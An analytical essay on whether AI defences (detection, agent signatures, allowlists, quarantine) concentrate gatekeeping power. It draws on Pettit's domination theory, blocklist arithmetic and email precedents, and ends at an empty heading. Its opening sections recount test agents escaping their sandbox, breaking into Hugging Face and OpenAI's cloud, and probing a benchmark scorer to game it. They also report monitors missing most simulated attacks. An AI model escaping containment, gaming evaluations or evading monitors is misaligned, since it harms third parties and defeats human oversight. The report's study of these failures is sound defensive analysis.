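# Whether defensive AI concentrates power in the platforms and states that operate it

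## What defensive AI does and who operates it

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as browsing, buying or running code, with little step-by-step human direction. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation that set it the task. Most agents do harmless work, but some do damage, either because the principal wants it or because the agent pursues a legitimate task in a way nobody intended. Defensive AI means the AI systems and surrounding infrastructure that people use to detect, refuse or stop harmful agents and attacks. The operator of a defence is whoever runs it and sets its rules. This may be a single shop, a company that filters traffic for many shops, a model developer or a government.

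### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, which had no direct internet connection, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not intended an attack on anyone outside the company. It was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, using a set of hacking exercises called the ExploitGym benchmark, and had switched off the filters that keep its public products away from high-risk cyber activity. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol among the models responsible, along with a more capable prototype that it later described as an internal research model.

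*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models and datasets it offers to the public. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that examined the agents' records at OpenAI's request, counted about 700 agents involved. They found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. OpenAI had first said that the agents wanted the answers to the test, but METR and Redwood found that the agents could already manufacture answers.

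Hugging Face noticed and ended the intrusion itself. The company uses a language model to sort through its security alerts, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits that system with flagging the break-in. Staff then fixed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen passwords and keys. When the company told the public on 16 July, it still did not know whose agents had carried out the intrusion.

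OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had touched its data. An internal alert came on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible on 20 July and publicly admitted it the next day. This chronology comes from OpenAI's own report, since METR and Redwood looked only at the week of 7 to 13 July, but OpenAI had little reason to invent an account that makes it look bad.

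Sabin reports that an earlier warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in the test environment and the on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. About a month before that, an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission. So the trouble at OpenAI was only partly a failure to detect, because staff also chose not to stop activity they had noticed and could have stopped.

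### Following one purchase

In addition to detection, defensive AI identifies agents, admits or refuses them, and quarantines them. Quarantine means cutting a running agent or model off from users, networks, accounts or computing power. All four functions can apply to a routine errand as well as a break-in.

Suppose a customer asks an OpenAI agent to buy a kettle from an online shop. The agent opens the shop's pages in a browser that runs on OpenAI's servers. The shop has hired Cloudflare, a network intermediary that carries and filters traffic for many websites. Every request from the agent therefore travels from OpenAI to Cloudflare before reaching the shop.

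Shopping by AI agents is still at an early stage. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle a transaction for them. *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026) cites a retail federation's figures showing that 59% of American shoppers planned to use AI over the Black Friday weekend. The rules that operators write now for a modest number of buying agents may soon govern many more.

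OpenAI has the first chance to detect trouble, because the agent runs on its machines. Its model can decline the task, and its staff can watch the agent work. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes the monitoring that OpenAI adopted after July, in which an AI monitor reads the reasoning that an agent writes out as it works and alerts staff when the agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Such monitors miss a lot. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried its own monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten.

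Cloudflare sees an agent's requests but not the reasoning behind them. It can check how fast the requests arrive and whether the agent obeys robots.txt, a file in which a website lists what automated visitors should leave alone. These checks expose an agent that sends the shop thousands of requests a minute, but one that buys a kettle with someone else's card looks much like any other customer.

Cloudflare identifies the agent by a digital signature, a short piece of data that the sender computes from a message with a secret key. The sender also publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has since altered the signed parts. OpenAI signs each request from its cloud browser and publishes the public key on chatgpt.com, according to *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, its help page for website owners.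 Cloudflare and several of its competitors fetch the key and check the signature automatically. Cloudflare also keeps a public directory, in which *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* links the agent to OpenAI and to the address of its key.

The shop can use a valid signature to confirm that the request came from OpenAI's browser, but not to identify the customer or tell whether the errand is honest. Cloudflare's documentation, *Verified bots*, acknowledges that a website may trust the firm that runs an agent without trusting every person who uses it. Cloudflare is experimenting with passing along some information about the user as well.

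The shop may also want a credential, which is anything a person or program presents to show who it is or what it may do, such as a password, an access token or a staff badge. If the customer lets the agent log in to her account at the shop, her password is the credential. A credential is useful evidence but far from conclusive, because it works just as well for someone who has stolen it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used stolen credentials for part of the break-in.

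The next step is screening, the decision to admit or refuse a visitor. Operators mostly make this decision in advance by keeping lists. A blocklist admits everyone except the visitors it names, while an allowlist admits only those it names. The choice between them hardly matters for OpenAI's agent, which every operator knows. It matters a great deal for a new agent from a small developer, because a blocklist would let it in and an allowlist would keep it out just for being unknown.

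Cloudflare decides which agents go on what it calls the "global allowlist". Developers apply, and the company approves agents that identify themselves honestly and do not abuse their access. It sorts them by behaviour, with a separate category for those that make purchases. It can also remove an agent from the list for reasons such as an unrepaired security flaw or traffic that does not match the agent's declared purpose.

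The shop's owner still has the final say in principle, and can use the Cloudflare dashboard to set OpenAI's agent to "Allow" or leave it blocked. In practice, many owners will never visit that page, so their shops will keep the default setting. Vercel, a company that hosts websites, lets OpenAI's signed requests through without any action by the owner. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud division, announced that its web firewall would also admit verified agents by default. A shop may also turn agents away for its own reasons. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) reports that Amazon did so in the autumn of 2026, when it banned Meta's Muse assistant while Shopify welcomed it.

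Suppose, finally, that the shop has let the agent in and the agent starts trying to open other customers' orders. Someone then has to quarantine it. The shop can end the session and lock the account, Cloudflare can block further requests, and OpenAI can halt the agent itself. Axios reports that since July, OpenAI's responders have had to pause flagged activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the evaluation had continued because the people on call saw no need to stop it. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

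The scope of a quarantine can vary widely. "Agent Kill Switch", a product from Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft, can halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. Stopping one request might block a single customer's order for a kettle, while stopping the account shuts down every agent the company runs, including those doing nothing wrong.

### Four kinds of operator

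Websites, network intermediaries, AI developers and states all operate defensive AI. They differ most in how widely their refusals apply.

A website can block AI agents, but its rule applies only to that site. If a shop refuses an agent sent to buy a kettle, the customer may be annoyed, but she can send the agent to another shop or buy the kettle herself.

A network intermediary sets rules that take effect at many sites at once. When Cloudflare removes an agent from its list, the agent loses its standing at every site that relies on the list, and the owners of those sites may not notice. They can still overrule Cloudflare, which is an important limit, but only if they know about the removal.

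A shop can refuse any user's agent on its own site, whereas OpenAI, as the AI developer, can stop its own users' agents from shopping anywhere, even at shops that would accept them. Hugging Face faced a limit like the shop's in the July incident. It threw the agents off its own servers but could not switch them off. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure, agents in OpenAI's test environment gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud, as Sabin recounts. Only OpenAI could deal with the models at the source, and it eventually deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and closed it to its researchers.

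The state acts by giving orders to the other operators and is not itself on the path between customer and shop. For example, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced after the incident, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model (DW, *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026). Such an order could affect every user of the model, and neither shops nor customers could opt out.

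A company can have more than one role. Amazon acts as a website when it bans a rival's shopping agent, and as a network intermediary when AWS's firewall admits verified agents to other people's websites. The operators also depend on one another. The shop trusts Cloudflare to check signatures, and Cloudflare can check them only because OpenAI publishes a key. A refusal at the shop may therefore have started with a company the customer has never heard of.

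### Power over people who are not attackers

A defence is supposed to give its operator power over attackers. It is harder to tell whether running these functions also gives the operator power over people who are not attackers, such as legitimate customers, small developers, researchers and even other defenders.

Hugging Face was in that position while responding to a hack of its own systems. Its staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the intruder had done, and they first tried commercial models. The work meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the developers' safety filters blocked the requests because, as Hugging Face put it, the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker." Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models were Anthropic's Opus and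 Fable.

The developers' filters constrained an innocent victim, but only until it found an alternative. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run) from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The company said it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its cyber capabilities. Running AI models is Hugging Face's business, but a hospital or a town council in the same position might not have had a capable model and the machines to run it on.

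This case shows the opposite danger just as clearly. If Hugging Face had not been running its own defence, hundreds of agents would have gone on exploring its servers without their developer's knowledge. An intruder would have had power over the people who keep private data there, with no rules to limit it and no way for them to appeal. An account of the power that operators gain from defences has to weigh it against the power that others would gain without them.

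A refusal is a bigger problem for the developer of a new shopping agent than for a customer. If the shop turns away a customer's agent, she can visit the site and buy the kettle herself. If Cloudflare declines to list the developer's agent, the developer can apply again or try to persuade website owners one at a time.

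## What it means for a defender to concentrate power

Gatekeeping power is the ability to exclude others from something they need, at one's own discretion and without effective appeal. When Cloudflare declines to list a new shopping agent, for example, the developer may suffer a minor nuisance or lose the whole business, depending on how badly the developer needs the listing, how free Cloudflare is to refuse it, and what the developer can do about a refusal.

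The term comes from the study of internet platforms. In *Regulating Informational Infrastructure*, Rahman lists gatekeeping power, alongside transmission and scoring power, as a form of control that platforms exercise. Rahman worries that people overlook such control because a network can look decentralised while a few companies have outsized economic power over it.

### Three tests

Whether those a defender excludes can go elsewhere depends on who they are. Hugging Face could find an alternative when commercial models refused its requests, but a hospital in the same position might not have. Cloudflare's paying customers are website owners, who can switch to a competitor if they dislike its service. If Cloudflare blocks a developer's shopping agent, the developer cannot make those owners switch, so competition for their business may not help the developer.

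A decision to exclude someone is discretionary to the extent that the operator can make it for any reason it likes, with few consequences for itself. Checking a digital signature leaves almost no discretion, because the signature is either valid or invalid. Judging whether an agent's traffic fits its declared purpose leaves much more. A published policy narrows the operator's discretion only if somebody can hold the operator to it. If the operator can rewrite the policy and exclude the agent under the new version the next day, the policy only describes what the operator currently intends to do.

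For an appeal to be effective, the developer has to learn of the refusal and the reason for it, reach someone who is willing and able to overturn it, and get an answer before the business fails. The reversal must also reach every site that acted on the original decision. Reapplying to Cloudflare is a weak form of appeal, since the new application goes to the company that rejected the first one.

An operator can fail any of the three tests partly or completely. A shop with no appeals process has little power over customers who can go next door, and a good appeals process can make an unavoidable checkpoint tolerable. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) distinguish the concentration of platform power from its degree (how consequential the interactions are) and its scope (how many kinds of action it covers). An operator that can keep agents out of ticket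 sales might fail all three tests as badly as one that can keep them out of banks, but exclusion from banks would do far more damage.

### Market share, skill and authority

A large market share is neither necessary nor sufficient for gatekeeping power. A firm that screens visitors for 60% of websites has little gatekeeping power if the other 40% sell the same goods and admit everyone. If a firm's customers include every bank in the country, it has a great deal of power even with a 5% share.

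Users can be shut out everywhere even when no firm is dominant. *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* (Boulos, 2025) argues that antitrust law is the wrong tool for this problem, because it corrects abuses of monopoly and the blocking of AI agents is an industry-wide practice. This description of antitrust law is slightly too narrow, since the law also forbids competitors to agree on a boycott, but it does not stop them from adopting the same policy separately. Boulos works for Imbue, a company that builds AI agents, and so has a stake in access for them, though the legal point holds regardless.

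Technical skill is also different from power. In July 2026 Hugging Face was better than OpenAI at noticing the intruders, but only OpenAI could switch them off. Similarly, someone who maintains a crude blocklist can exclude thousands of malicious agents if enough websites use it, while a researcher who writes excellent reports on those agents can't exclude any.

Legitimate authority concerns what someone is entitled to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three common conceptions of political authority: a justified liberty to issue and enforce directives, a power to impose duties, and a right to rule. An operator may have gatekeeping power without any of these. A regulator may be entitled to order a shutdown but have little gatekeeping power, because the courts can promptly overturn its orders. Saying that an operator has gatekeeping power therefore does not imply that it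 has done anything wrong.

### The gatekeeper that never abuses its position

Suppose that a network intermediary can exclude any agent but has only ever excluded harmful ones. Does it still have power over the developers whose agents it admits?

The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom implies that a defender can concentrate power even if it never interferes with anyone. On the view that Pettit attributes to Isaiah Berlin, a person is free if nobody interferes with her options, so that every door is open to her. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of those doors at will. Even if the doorkeeper never shuts one, the person gets through only because the doorkeeper lets her. Pettit calls this standby control. An employer who can fire staff at will has it, even if the employer is kind and never fires anyone.

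Pettit calls this condition domination. Gädeke (2019), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, quotes his standard definition, that one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other could make. The impeccable intermediary dominates agents if it can exclude them at its own discretion and nobody can make it reverse a decision. Its clean record is evidence of how it has used its power, but provides little evidence of how much power it has.

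Promises of good behaviour do not help much either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Domination* (2018), philosophers in Pettit's tradition hold that self-restraint by the powerful does not reduce domination and that only an external check does. On this view, a company's internal fairness board would not count as an external check if the company could dissolve it.

One objection is that counting the mere ability to interfere makes domination absurdly common. A strong man could overpower most of the people he meets, and a devoted carer could throw a patient down the stairs. One response, which the encyclopedia credits to Marilyn Friedman, is to count only actual or attempted interference. But that leaves out people who avoid interference by keeping the powerful happy. For example, a developer might drop a price-comparison feature for fear that an operator would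 dislike it, even though the operator has refused nothing.

A better reply is that domination depends on what someone can do without risking a penalty. A carer who harmed a patient would go to prison, so the physical ability to do it does not amount to domination. For operators, this turns a philosophical dispute into a factual question about what would happen to Cloudflare if it excluded an agent for no good reason. If it would lose customers or a lawsuit, it has less power than its technical position suggests.

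Standby control is also more dangerous to some of the people under it than to others. The political theorist Ian Shapiro gives the example of Senator Joseph McCarthy, who in the 1950s had the same power over Americans of the right and the left, although only the left had much reason to fear him. Similarly, an operator that sells its own shopping agent might have equal power over every developer, but developers of competing shopping agents have the most to fear.

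Pettit accepts that states need a lot of power to protect people from one another, but a state with that much power could dominate them itself. His remedy is to put the state under its citizens' shared control, and he proposes a "tough-luck test" for whether they have enough control. To pass, people who lose from a decision should have reason to think that they were just unlucky and that no hostile or indifferent will was behind it.

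This is a useful standard for appeals against operators. A developer who can see the rule and the evidence, and can confirm that the operator's own agent faced the same rule, may reasonably put a refusal down to bad luck. The comparison with states is limited, though, because citizens can vote out a government and developers have no vote at Cloudflare.

### Four firms and one blocklist

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which squares each firm's percentage share of a market and adds up the results. Suppose that four firms screen agents for all the websites in a country, with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. The index is

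40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

Four equal firms would score 2,500 and a monopoly 10,000. A score of 3,000 is high, since the US competition authorities' 2023 merger guidelines class markets scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated. But if the largest firm blocks an agent, the agent can still reach the other 60% of websites.

Now suppose all four firms import the same blocklist from an outside publisher and apply it automatically. The index is still 3,000, because no firm has gained or lost a customer. But an agent on the list can no longer reach any website. The publisher alone makes this decision, and it may have no share of the screening market. If the index counted shares of these decisions, it would be 10,000.

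Suppose that each of four firms, working alone, wrongly refuses 2% of harmless agents, and that the firms' mistakes are independent. The chance that all four refuse a given harmless agent is 0.02⁴, or about one in six million. If they share a list with the same error rate, the chance is one in fifty.

On average, a harmless agent loses 2% of the country's websites whether the lists are separate or shared. With separate lists, nearly 8% of harmless agents lose some websites and practically none lose them all. With the shared list, 2% lose all of them and the rest lose none. The shared list therefore concentrates the same amount of error on fewer agents and leaves them no alternative.

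Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that people worry too much about algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers use the same algorithm. Their main example is hiring. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. They accept that a shared algorithm would exclude more people if each firm hired everyone above a fixed score, but object that this assumes there are more jobs when firms use different algorithms.

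That objection is a good one in hiring, where places are limited, but it is weak here because a website that admits one honest agent still has room for the next, so it can screen agents against fixed thresholds. They also argue that bias is easier to find and remove when every outcome depends on one algorithm, and this point applies better here. A developer wrongly listed on a shared blocklist has to get one error corrected instead of four, which is a real advantage if the publisher responds to correction requests.

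Mail operators have long shared blocklists. According to *SPAM* (2011), mail servers look up senders in centrally maintained databases and can block a message before it enters the network. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) warns that a blacklist may include a legitimate address "erroneously or arbitrarily", and that spammers' misuse of some addresses can get an entire domain such as Hotmail blocked. Hiring offers an imperfect parallel. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), over 60% of Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies use the same résumé-screening service. Unlike with a single blocklist, these employers need not all apply the same criteria.

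Abolishing the shared list might not make the firms' decisions fully independent. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) hypothesize in *Picking on the Same Person* that decision-makers whose systems share components, such as training data or an underlying model, will tend to reject the same people. Four firms could each compile their own list from the same threat reports and still make many of the same mistakes.

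Frank Lovett, another philosopher in Pettit's tradition, holds that a group can dominate someone only if it is a latent team, meaning that its members have already solved the problem of acting together or are about to. If every possible coalition counted, everyone would dominate everyone, because any group of people could gang up on anyone. In the example, four firms with separate lists are only a possible coalition against a given agent, but if they use a shared list, its publisher has already coordinated them.

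### The argument by premise

The case that defensive AI concentrates power has five premises:

1. Defence rewards scale.
2. So few operators survive.
3. Their verdicts bind people who never chose them.
4. They have interests besides defence.
5. Nothing adequate checks them.

If all five are true, a few operators have gatekeeping power over people who are not attackers, along with a motive to misuse it.

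Larger operators would have an advantage in defense if seeing more attacks helped them stop the next one more reliably or cheaply. That premise would be false if small operators detected as many harmful agents as large ones, at similar cost and with no more false positives (harmless agents or people wrongly treated as harmful), or if the benefit of extra data leveled off early.

Even if scale helps, small operators might survive by pooling their data, or by buying detection from a large supplier and setting their own rules. If new operators kept appearing and lasting, and websites moved between them, that would be strong evidence against the premise that only a few operators survive. But those operators would have to make their decisions independently, so forty firms using the same blocklist would not be evidence against it.

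The least doubtful premise is that verdicts bind people who never chose the operator. A website's owner picks the firm that screens its visitors, and neither the visiting agent's developer nor its user gets a say. Evidence that website owners often review and overrule their operators' decisions could still undermine this premise, because the verdicts would then be only advice. So could evidence that developers can choose among several independent assessors whose approval most websites accept.

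Operators often have conflicts of interest, and some sell agents of their own. Kapoor and colleagues describe today's digital platforms as self-interested intermediaries that extract value from the parties they connect. The premise that operators have such conflicts would fail for one that only provided defence and had no financial stake in which agents it admitted. For the others, records showing that they refuse rivals' agents no more often than comparable agents would suggest that the conflict does little harm. On Pettit's account, though, the argument does not need this premise, because a disinterested operator would have just as much power, even if developers had less reason to fear it.

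Whether the checks on operators are adequate is partly a value judgement, but evidence also matters. The most persuasive evidence would be a record of courts, regulators or independent reviewers reversing operators' mistakes quickly and at a price a small developer can afford. Written rules are weaker evidence. For example, Kausche and Weiss argue in *Platform power and regulatory capture in digital governance* that the European Union's Digital Services Act, which was meant to constrain large platforms, ended up legitimising their position as gatekeepers.

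Monteiro (2026) goes further in *Platform Federalism*, objecting that procedural and reporting requirements for social media address how platforms govern but ignore who governs. This conflicts with the appeal test, because a developer who wins a prompt appeal escapes the operator's discretion in that case, but the operator still writes the rules for the next one. An appeal is therefore a limited check if it can only enforce the operator's own rules, and a much stronger one if it can also strike down an unreasonable rule, even if it does not give developers a share in governing.

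Critics of central defence most need to show that checks on operators are weak. If outsiders could promptly reverse bad decisions, even an operator with most of the market would have little gatekeeping power. Critics have less need to show that defence works better at scale, because even if it doesn't, operators might adopt a common blocklist for convenience, and power would still concentrate.

### Weak defence also concentrates power

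Even if the critics prove that defenders concentrate power, weaker defence would not necessarily spread it more widely, because attackers can exclude people too. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, someone floods a website with traffic from many machines until real visitors cannot get through. The attacker decides alone to cut the owner off from something she needs, and she cannot appeal. The attacker therefore meets the three tests for gatekeeping power more fully than any security company does.

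Denial-of-service attacks are common. *Millions of Targets Under Attack* (Jonker, King and colleagues, 2017) found that attacks involved an average of 3% of all .com, .net and .org websites every day. *20 Years of DDoS* (2019) describes protection rackets in which criminals threaten gaming and gambling sites with an attack unless they pay.

An attacker's power can be temporary, as in a single break-in, while a network intermediary's power lasts. Pettit distinguishes the passing advantage of a mugger from power that rests on a lasting inequality, and Gädeke objects that treating every capacity to interfere as domination stretches the idea too far. The contrast between attacker and intermediary is much less convincing when the attacker is a racketeer who can return each month with a new demand, or someone who can send out hundreds of AI agents that run continuously.

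The way victims respond to attacks concentrates power a second time. *Fine-Grained Endpoint-Driven In-Network Traffic Control for Proactive DDoS Attack Mitigation*, a 2017 study of defences against such floods, found that over 80% of the potential victims interviewed bought protection from cloud security companies. These companies filter traffic by proprietary rules. *20 Years of DDoS* argues that "in a sense, we have privatized our police force" because there is no official remedy, and it puts the market for such protection at $1.94 billion in 2018.

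AI agents could push people to depend on large services for protection. A small shop that cannot tell a thief's agent from a customer's may close its website and sell through a large marketplace, whose owner then sets the terms. A bank can hire its own security staff and stay independent. Weak defence thus favours attackers, the few services that can protect others, and anyone who can afford their own protection.

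An equal balance of power does not make an undefended world attractive either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Andreas Schmidt's example of two evenly matched gunslingers in a lawless land. Schmidt argues that they dominate each other, because whichever draws first can end all of the other's choices. Callum Zavos MacRae objects that domination requires unequal status, and the gunslingers have equal status. Whether or not their situation counts as domination, few people would choose it over having a sheriff.

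This argument is a strong reason to have defences, but not to accept whichever defence is on offer. It is unfair to compare a central operator with a world without attacks, or only with a world without defences, because there are other ways to defend. These include separate operators, central operators under outside review, and the widely available protective tools that advocates of "defensive acceleration" want to develop faster than harmful technology.

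For the four screening firms, almost any competent blocklist might be better than none. A shared list without outside review is harder to justify when the alternatives are four separate lists or a shared list whose errors an outside reviewer can correct. If the unreviewed list stops many more attacks than either alternative, that may justify shutting 2% of harmless agents out of every website in the country. If it stops only a few more, it adds very little protection while giving its publisher a great deal of power.

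## Whether defence favours large operators

The case that defensive AI concentrates power begins with the premise that large operators have an advantage in defence. They might defend better or more cheaply because they see more attacks, spread fixed costs over more customers, and have better records of who has behaved well.

Fixed costs are the simplest reason defence might favour large operators. Suppose a detection system costs $10 million a year to build and run, however many people it protects. An operator with ten million customers pays $1 per customer, while one with 100,000 pays $100. A small shop can avoid this problem by renting its defence from a company like Cloudflare, but then one more site relies on Cloudflare's judgement. Language models may be making it cheaper for operators to run their own defence. Hugging Face, for example, used a language model to flag the July break-in.

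Reputation data gives large operators a less obvious advantage. *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, who worked at Google, describes how the company keeps a running count of the spam and legitimate mail from each source, such as a domain or an internet address. The counts come partly from automatic classifiers and partly from users who click "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". Google turns them into a score and sends mail from sources with very low scores straight to the spam folder.

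Many users never mark messages as "spam" or "not spam", so it takes a lot of mail to judge a sender. Suppose 0.3% of one sender's messages draw a complaint, and 0.1% of another's. A provider that receives 100 messages from each will probably see no complaints about either. A provider that receives 100,000 from each will see about 300 and 100, and can easily tell the two apart.

### A campaign of fifty attempts

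The value of seeing more attacks is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Suppose that an attacker makes 50 attempts at targets chosen at random. An operator that handles 1% of all traffic has a 99% chance of missing any one attempt, so its chance of seeing at least one is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395, or about 40%.

An operator that handles 20% of traffic has a chance of 1 − 0.8⁵⁰, or more than 99.99%. The table also includes two mid-sized operators and a much smaller campaign.

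| Operator's share of traffic | Chance of seeing a 50-attempt campaign | Chance of seeing a 5-attempt campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 5% |
| 5% | 92% | 23% |
| 10% | 99.5% | 41% |
| 20% | over 99.99% | 67% |

Against the large campaign, the benefit of size levels off early. An operator that doubles its share from 10% to 20% raises its chance of seeing at least one attempt by only half a percentage point. Against the small campaign, the same growth adds 26 points, so scale matters more when attackers are selective. A larger operator also tends to detect a campaign sooner. The first attempt the 20% operator sees is, on average, the fifth, when most of a 50-attempt campaign is still to come.

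Suppose twenty operators with 1% of traffic each immediately tell one another about every attempt they see. Together they see 20% of traffic, so each learns of the campaign as early and as reliably as the large operator does. In this example, the advantage comes from combining the data, whether or not one company owns it.

The example assumes that an operator recognises every attack it sees. If operators recognise only one in ten of the attempts they see, the large operator's chance of catching the 50-attempt campaign falls to 64% and a lone small operator's to 5%. The twenty small operators can still reach 64% by sharing data, but only if they recognise attacks as well as the large one does, so pooling does not help an operator that cannot afford a good detector.

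### Sharing between real defenders

Real attackers do not choose targets at random. Katti, Krishnamurthy and Katabi, in *Collaborating Against Common Enemies*, studied alerts from 1,700 intrusion sensors in the United States and Europe, mostly from the winter of 2004–05. About 20% of the attacking addresses hit more than one network, and those addresses accounted for 40% of all alerts. The victims fell into stable groups of four to six networks, apparently because attackers were working through a list of targets or looking for particular software.

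In a simulation, networks that shared alerts only within their own group detected 95% of the attackers they would have detected by sharing with all 1,700. Sharing with the same number of random partners was hardly better than working alone. Small operators may therefore need only a few well-chosen partners, but they would have to share alerts quickly, because an attacker typically reached the next network within minutes.

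Katti and colleagues tracked attackers by internet address, which may work less well against AI agents. Someone who runs an agent on rented cloud machines can easily change its address, and the agent may share an address with thousands of harmless agents. Defenders would then have to exchange more detailed descriptions of an agent's behaviour, which are more likely to reveal private information about the defenders' customers.

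Defenders may also refuse to share information. Banks hire "take-down" companies to remove phishing sites, which imitate a bank's website to steal passwords. In 2008 the security researchers Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton compared lists of phishing sites from two such companies that did not share them. According to *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a post on the Cambridge security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, a site stayed up about five days longer if the company responsible for removing it did not know about it, though a competitor often did. Using a "rough and ready" model, Moore and Clayton estimated that this put an extra $326 million a year at risk.

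Eric Olson, a vice president at the take-down company Cyveillance, objected that forced sharing would hurt customers, because the best companies would stop investing in detection if they had to give the results to weaker rivals. Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?* concedes that free-riding is a real concern and proposes that companies pay for the useful reports they receive. Olson's objection shows why the result for the twenty small operators is optimistic, whether or not such payments would work. Pooling would make them as well informed as a single large operator, but each has a commercial reason to keep its best data to itself, a problem the large operator does not have.

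### Concentration in email

Email is a useful precedent because its protocol is open and anyone can run a mail server. The owner of each internet domain publishes which server accepts its mail, so researchers can count how many domains use each provider.

*Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021) followed 93,538 popular domains from 2017 to 2021. The combined share of the five largest companies rose from 40.1% to 49.0%, with Google's share rising from 26.2% to 28.5% and Microsoft's from 7.9% to 10.8%. The proportion of domains running their own mail server fell from 11.7% to 7.9%.

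*Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) gives more recent figures. In July 2026 Google received the mail for 21.8% of the popular domains in his sample and Microsoft for 16.8%, while no other named provider had more than 1.9%. Berezin puts self-hosting at 22.4%, down from 44.6% in 2016.

Berezin's figure for self-hosting is probably too high. He identifies providers by the mail server's name, but Liu and colleagues showed that a server named after a company may belong to Google. He also switched to a different list of domains in 2022, so the size of the fall is uncertain. His figures for the two leaders are more reliable, since W3Techs (2025) reports that 23.3% of the million most popular websites use Gmail and 17.4% use Microsoft.

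Email senders depend on Google more than the usual measure of market concentration indicates. The 2021 shares give a Herfindahl index of a little under 1,000, well below the 1,800 threshold for high concentration. But those shares are based on a count of domains, which gives gmail.com, with its enormous number of personal accounts, the same weight as a small business's domain. Senders also cannot avoid Google by switching providers, because any email to a Gmail user has to pass through Gmail's filter.

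### The bulk-sender rules

In February 2024, Google introduced new requirements for everyone who sends mail to personal Gmail accounts, and Yahoo introduced requirements for bulk senders the same year. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require every sender to authenticate mail with SPF (a published list of the servers that may send for a domain) or DKIM (a digital signature on each message), use an encrypted connection, and keep the rate of spam reports below 0.3%.

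Google requires bulk senders, meaning anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day, to use both SPF and DKIM. They must also publish a DMARC policy, which sets out what receivers should do with messages that fail the checks, and let people unsubscribe from marketing with one click. A sender that reaches the threshold once is permanently classed as a bulk sender, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. In November 2025, Google began enforcing these rules more strictly, including with permanent rejections.

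The rules are public, they are lighter for small senders, and Google gives a reason when it rejects a message for breaking them. They also led many domain owners to adopt DMARC. Berezin found a jump in adoption after the announcement, and 458,467 domains in his sample now have a policy. Fewer than half of these policies call for receivers to quarantine or reject every message that fails DMARC checks, because Google accepts a policy that calls for no action. The rise in adoption is therefore better evidence of Google's influence than of improved security.

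Following Gmail's rules does not guarantee delivery, because Gmail also filters by reputation. Google advises new senders to start with few messages and increase the volume slowly, and it does not accept allowlist requests from email providers. Only bulk senders that meet every requirement can ask for help with delivery problems. Someone who sends twenty messages a day from a home server therefore has fewer rules to follow but no similar way to appeal.

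Sean Kamath, who runs mail servers for his family, commented under Berezin's article that Google usually marks the family's mail as spam and that Hotmail reports the server as blocked. Berezin replied that the Hotmail block almost certainly came from an internal Microsoft list. He said that requests through Microsoft's removal form sometimes get no answer or a canned reply, but that Microsoft does remove small senders when the process works. Hackaday (2022) reported a similar complaint from Carlos Fenollosa, who blamed large providers' heavy-handed spam measures for the bleak prospects of people who run their own mail servers.

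Such anecdotes cannot show how often legitimate mail goes missing, but the imbalance behind them is real. Nottingham, in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, points out that a small mail server suffers badly if a large one classifies its messages as unwanted, and has "little recourse". Recipients are affected too. According to *Heads in the Clouds* (2021), a study of universities that use cloud services, a university may hand its email provider the decision about which messages reach staff and students.

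### Other reasons for email's concentration

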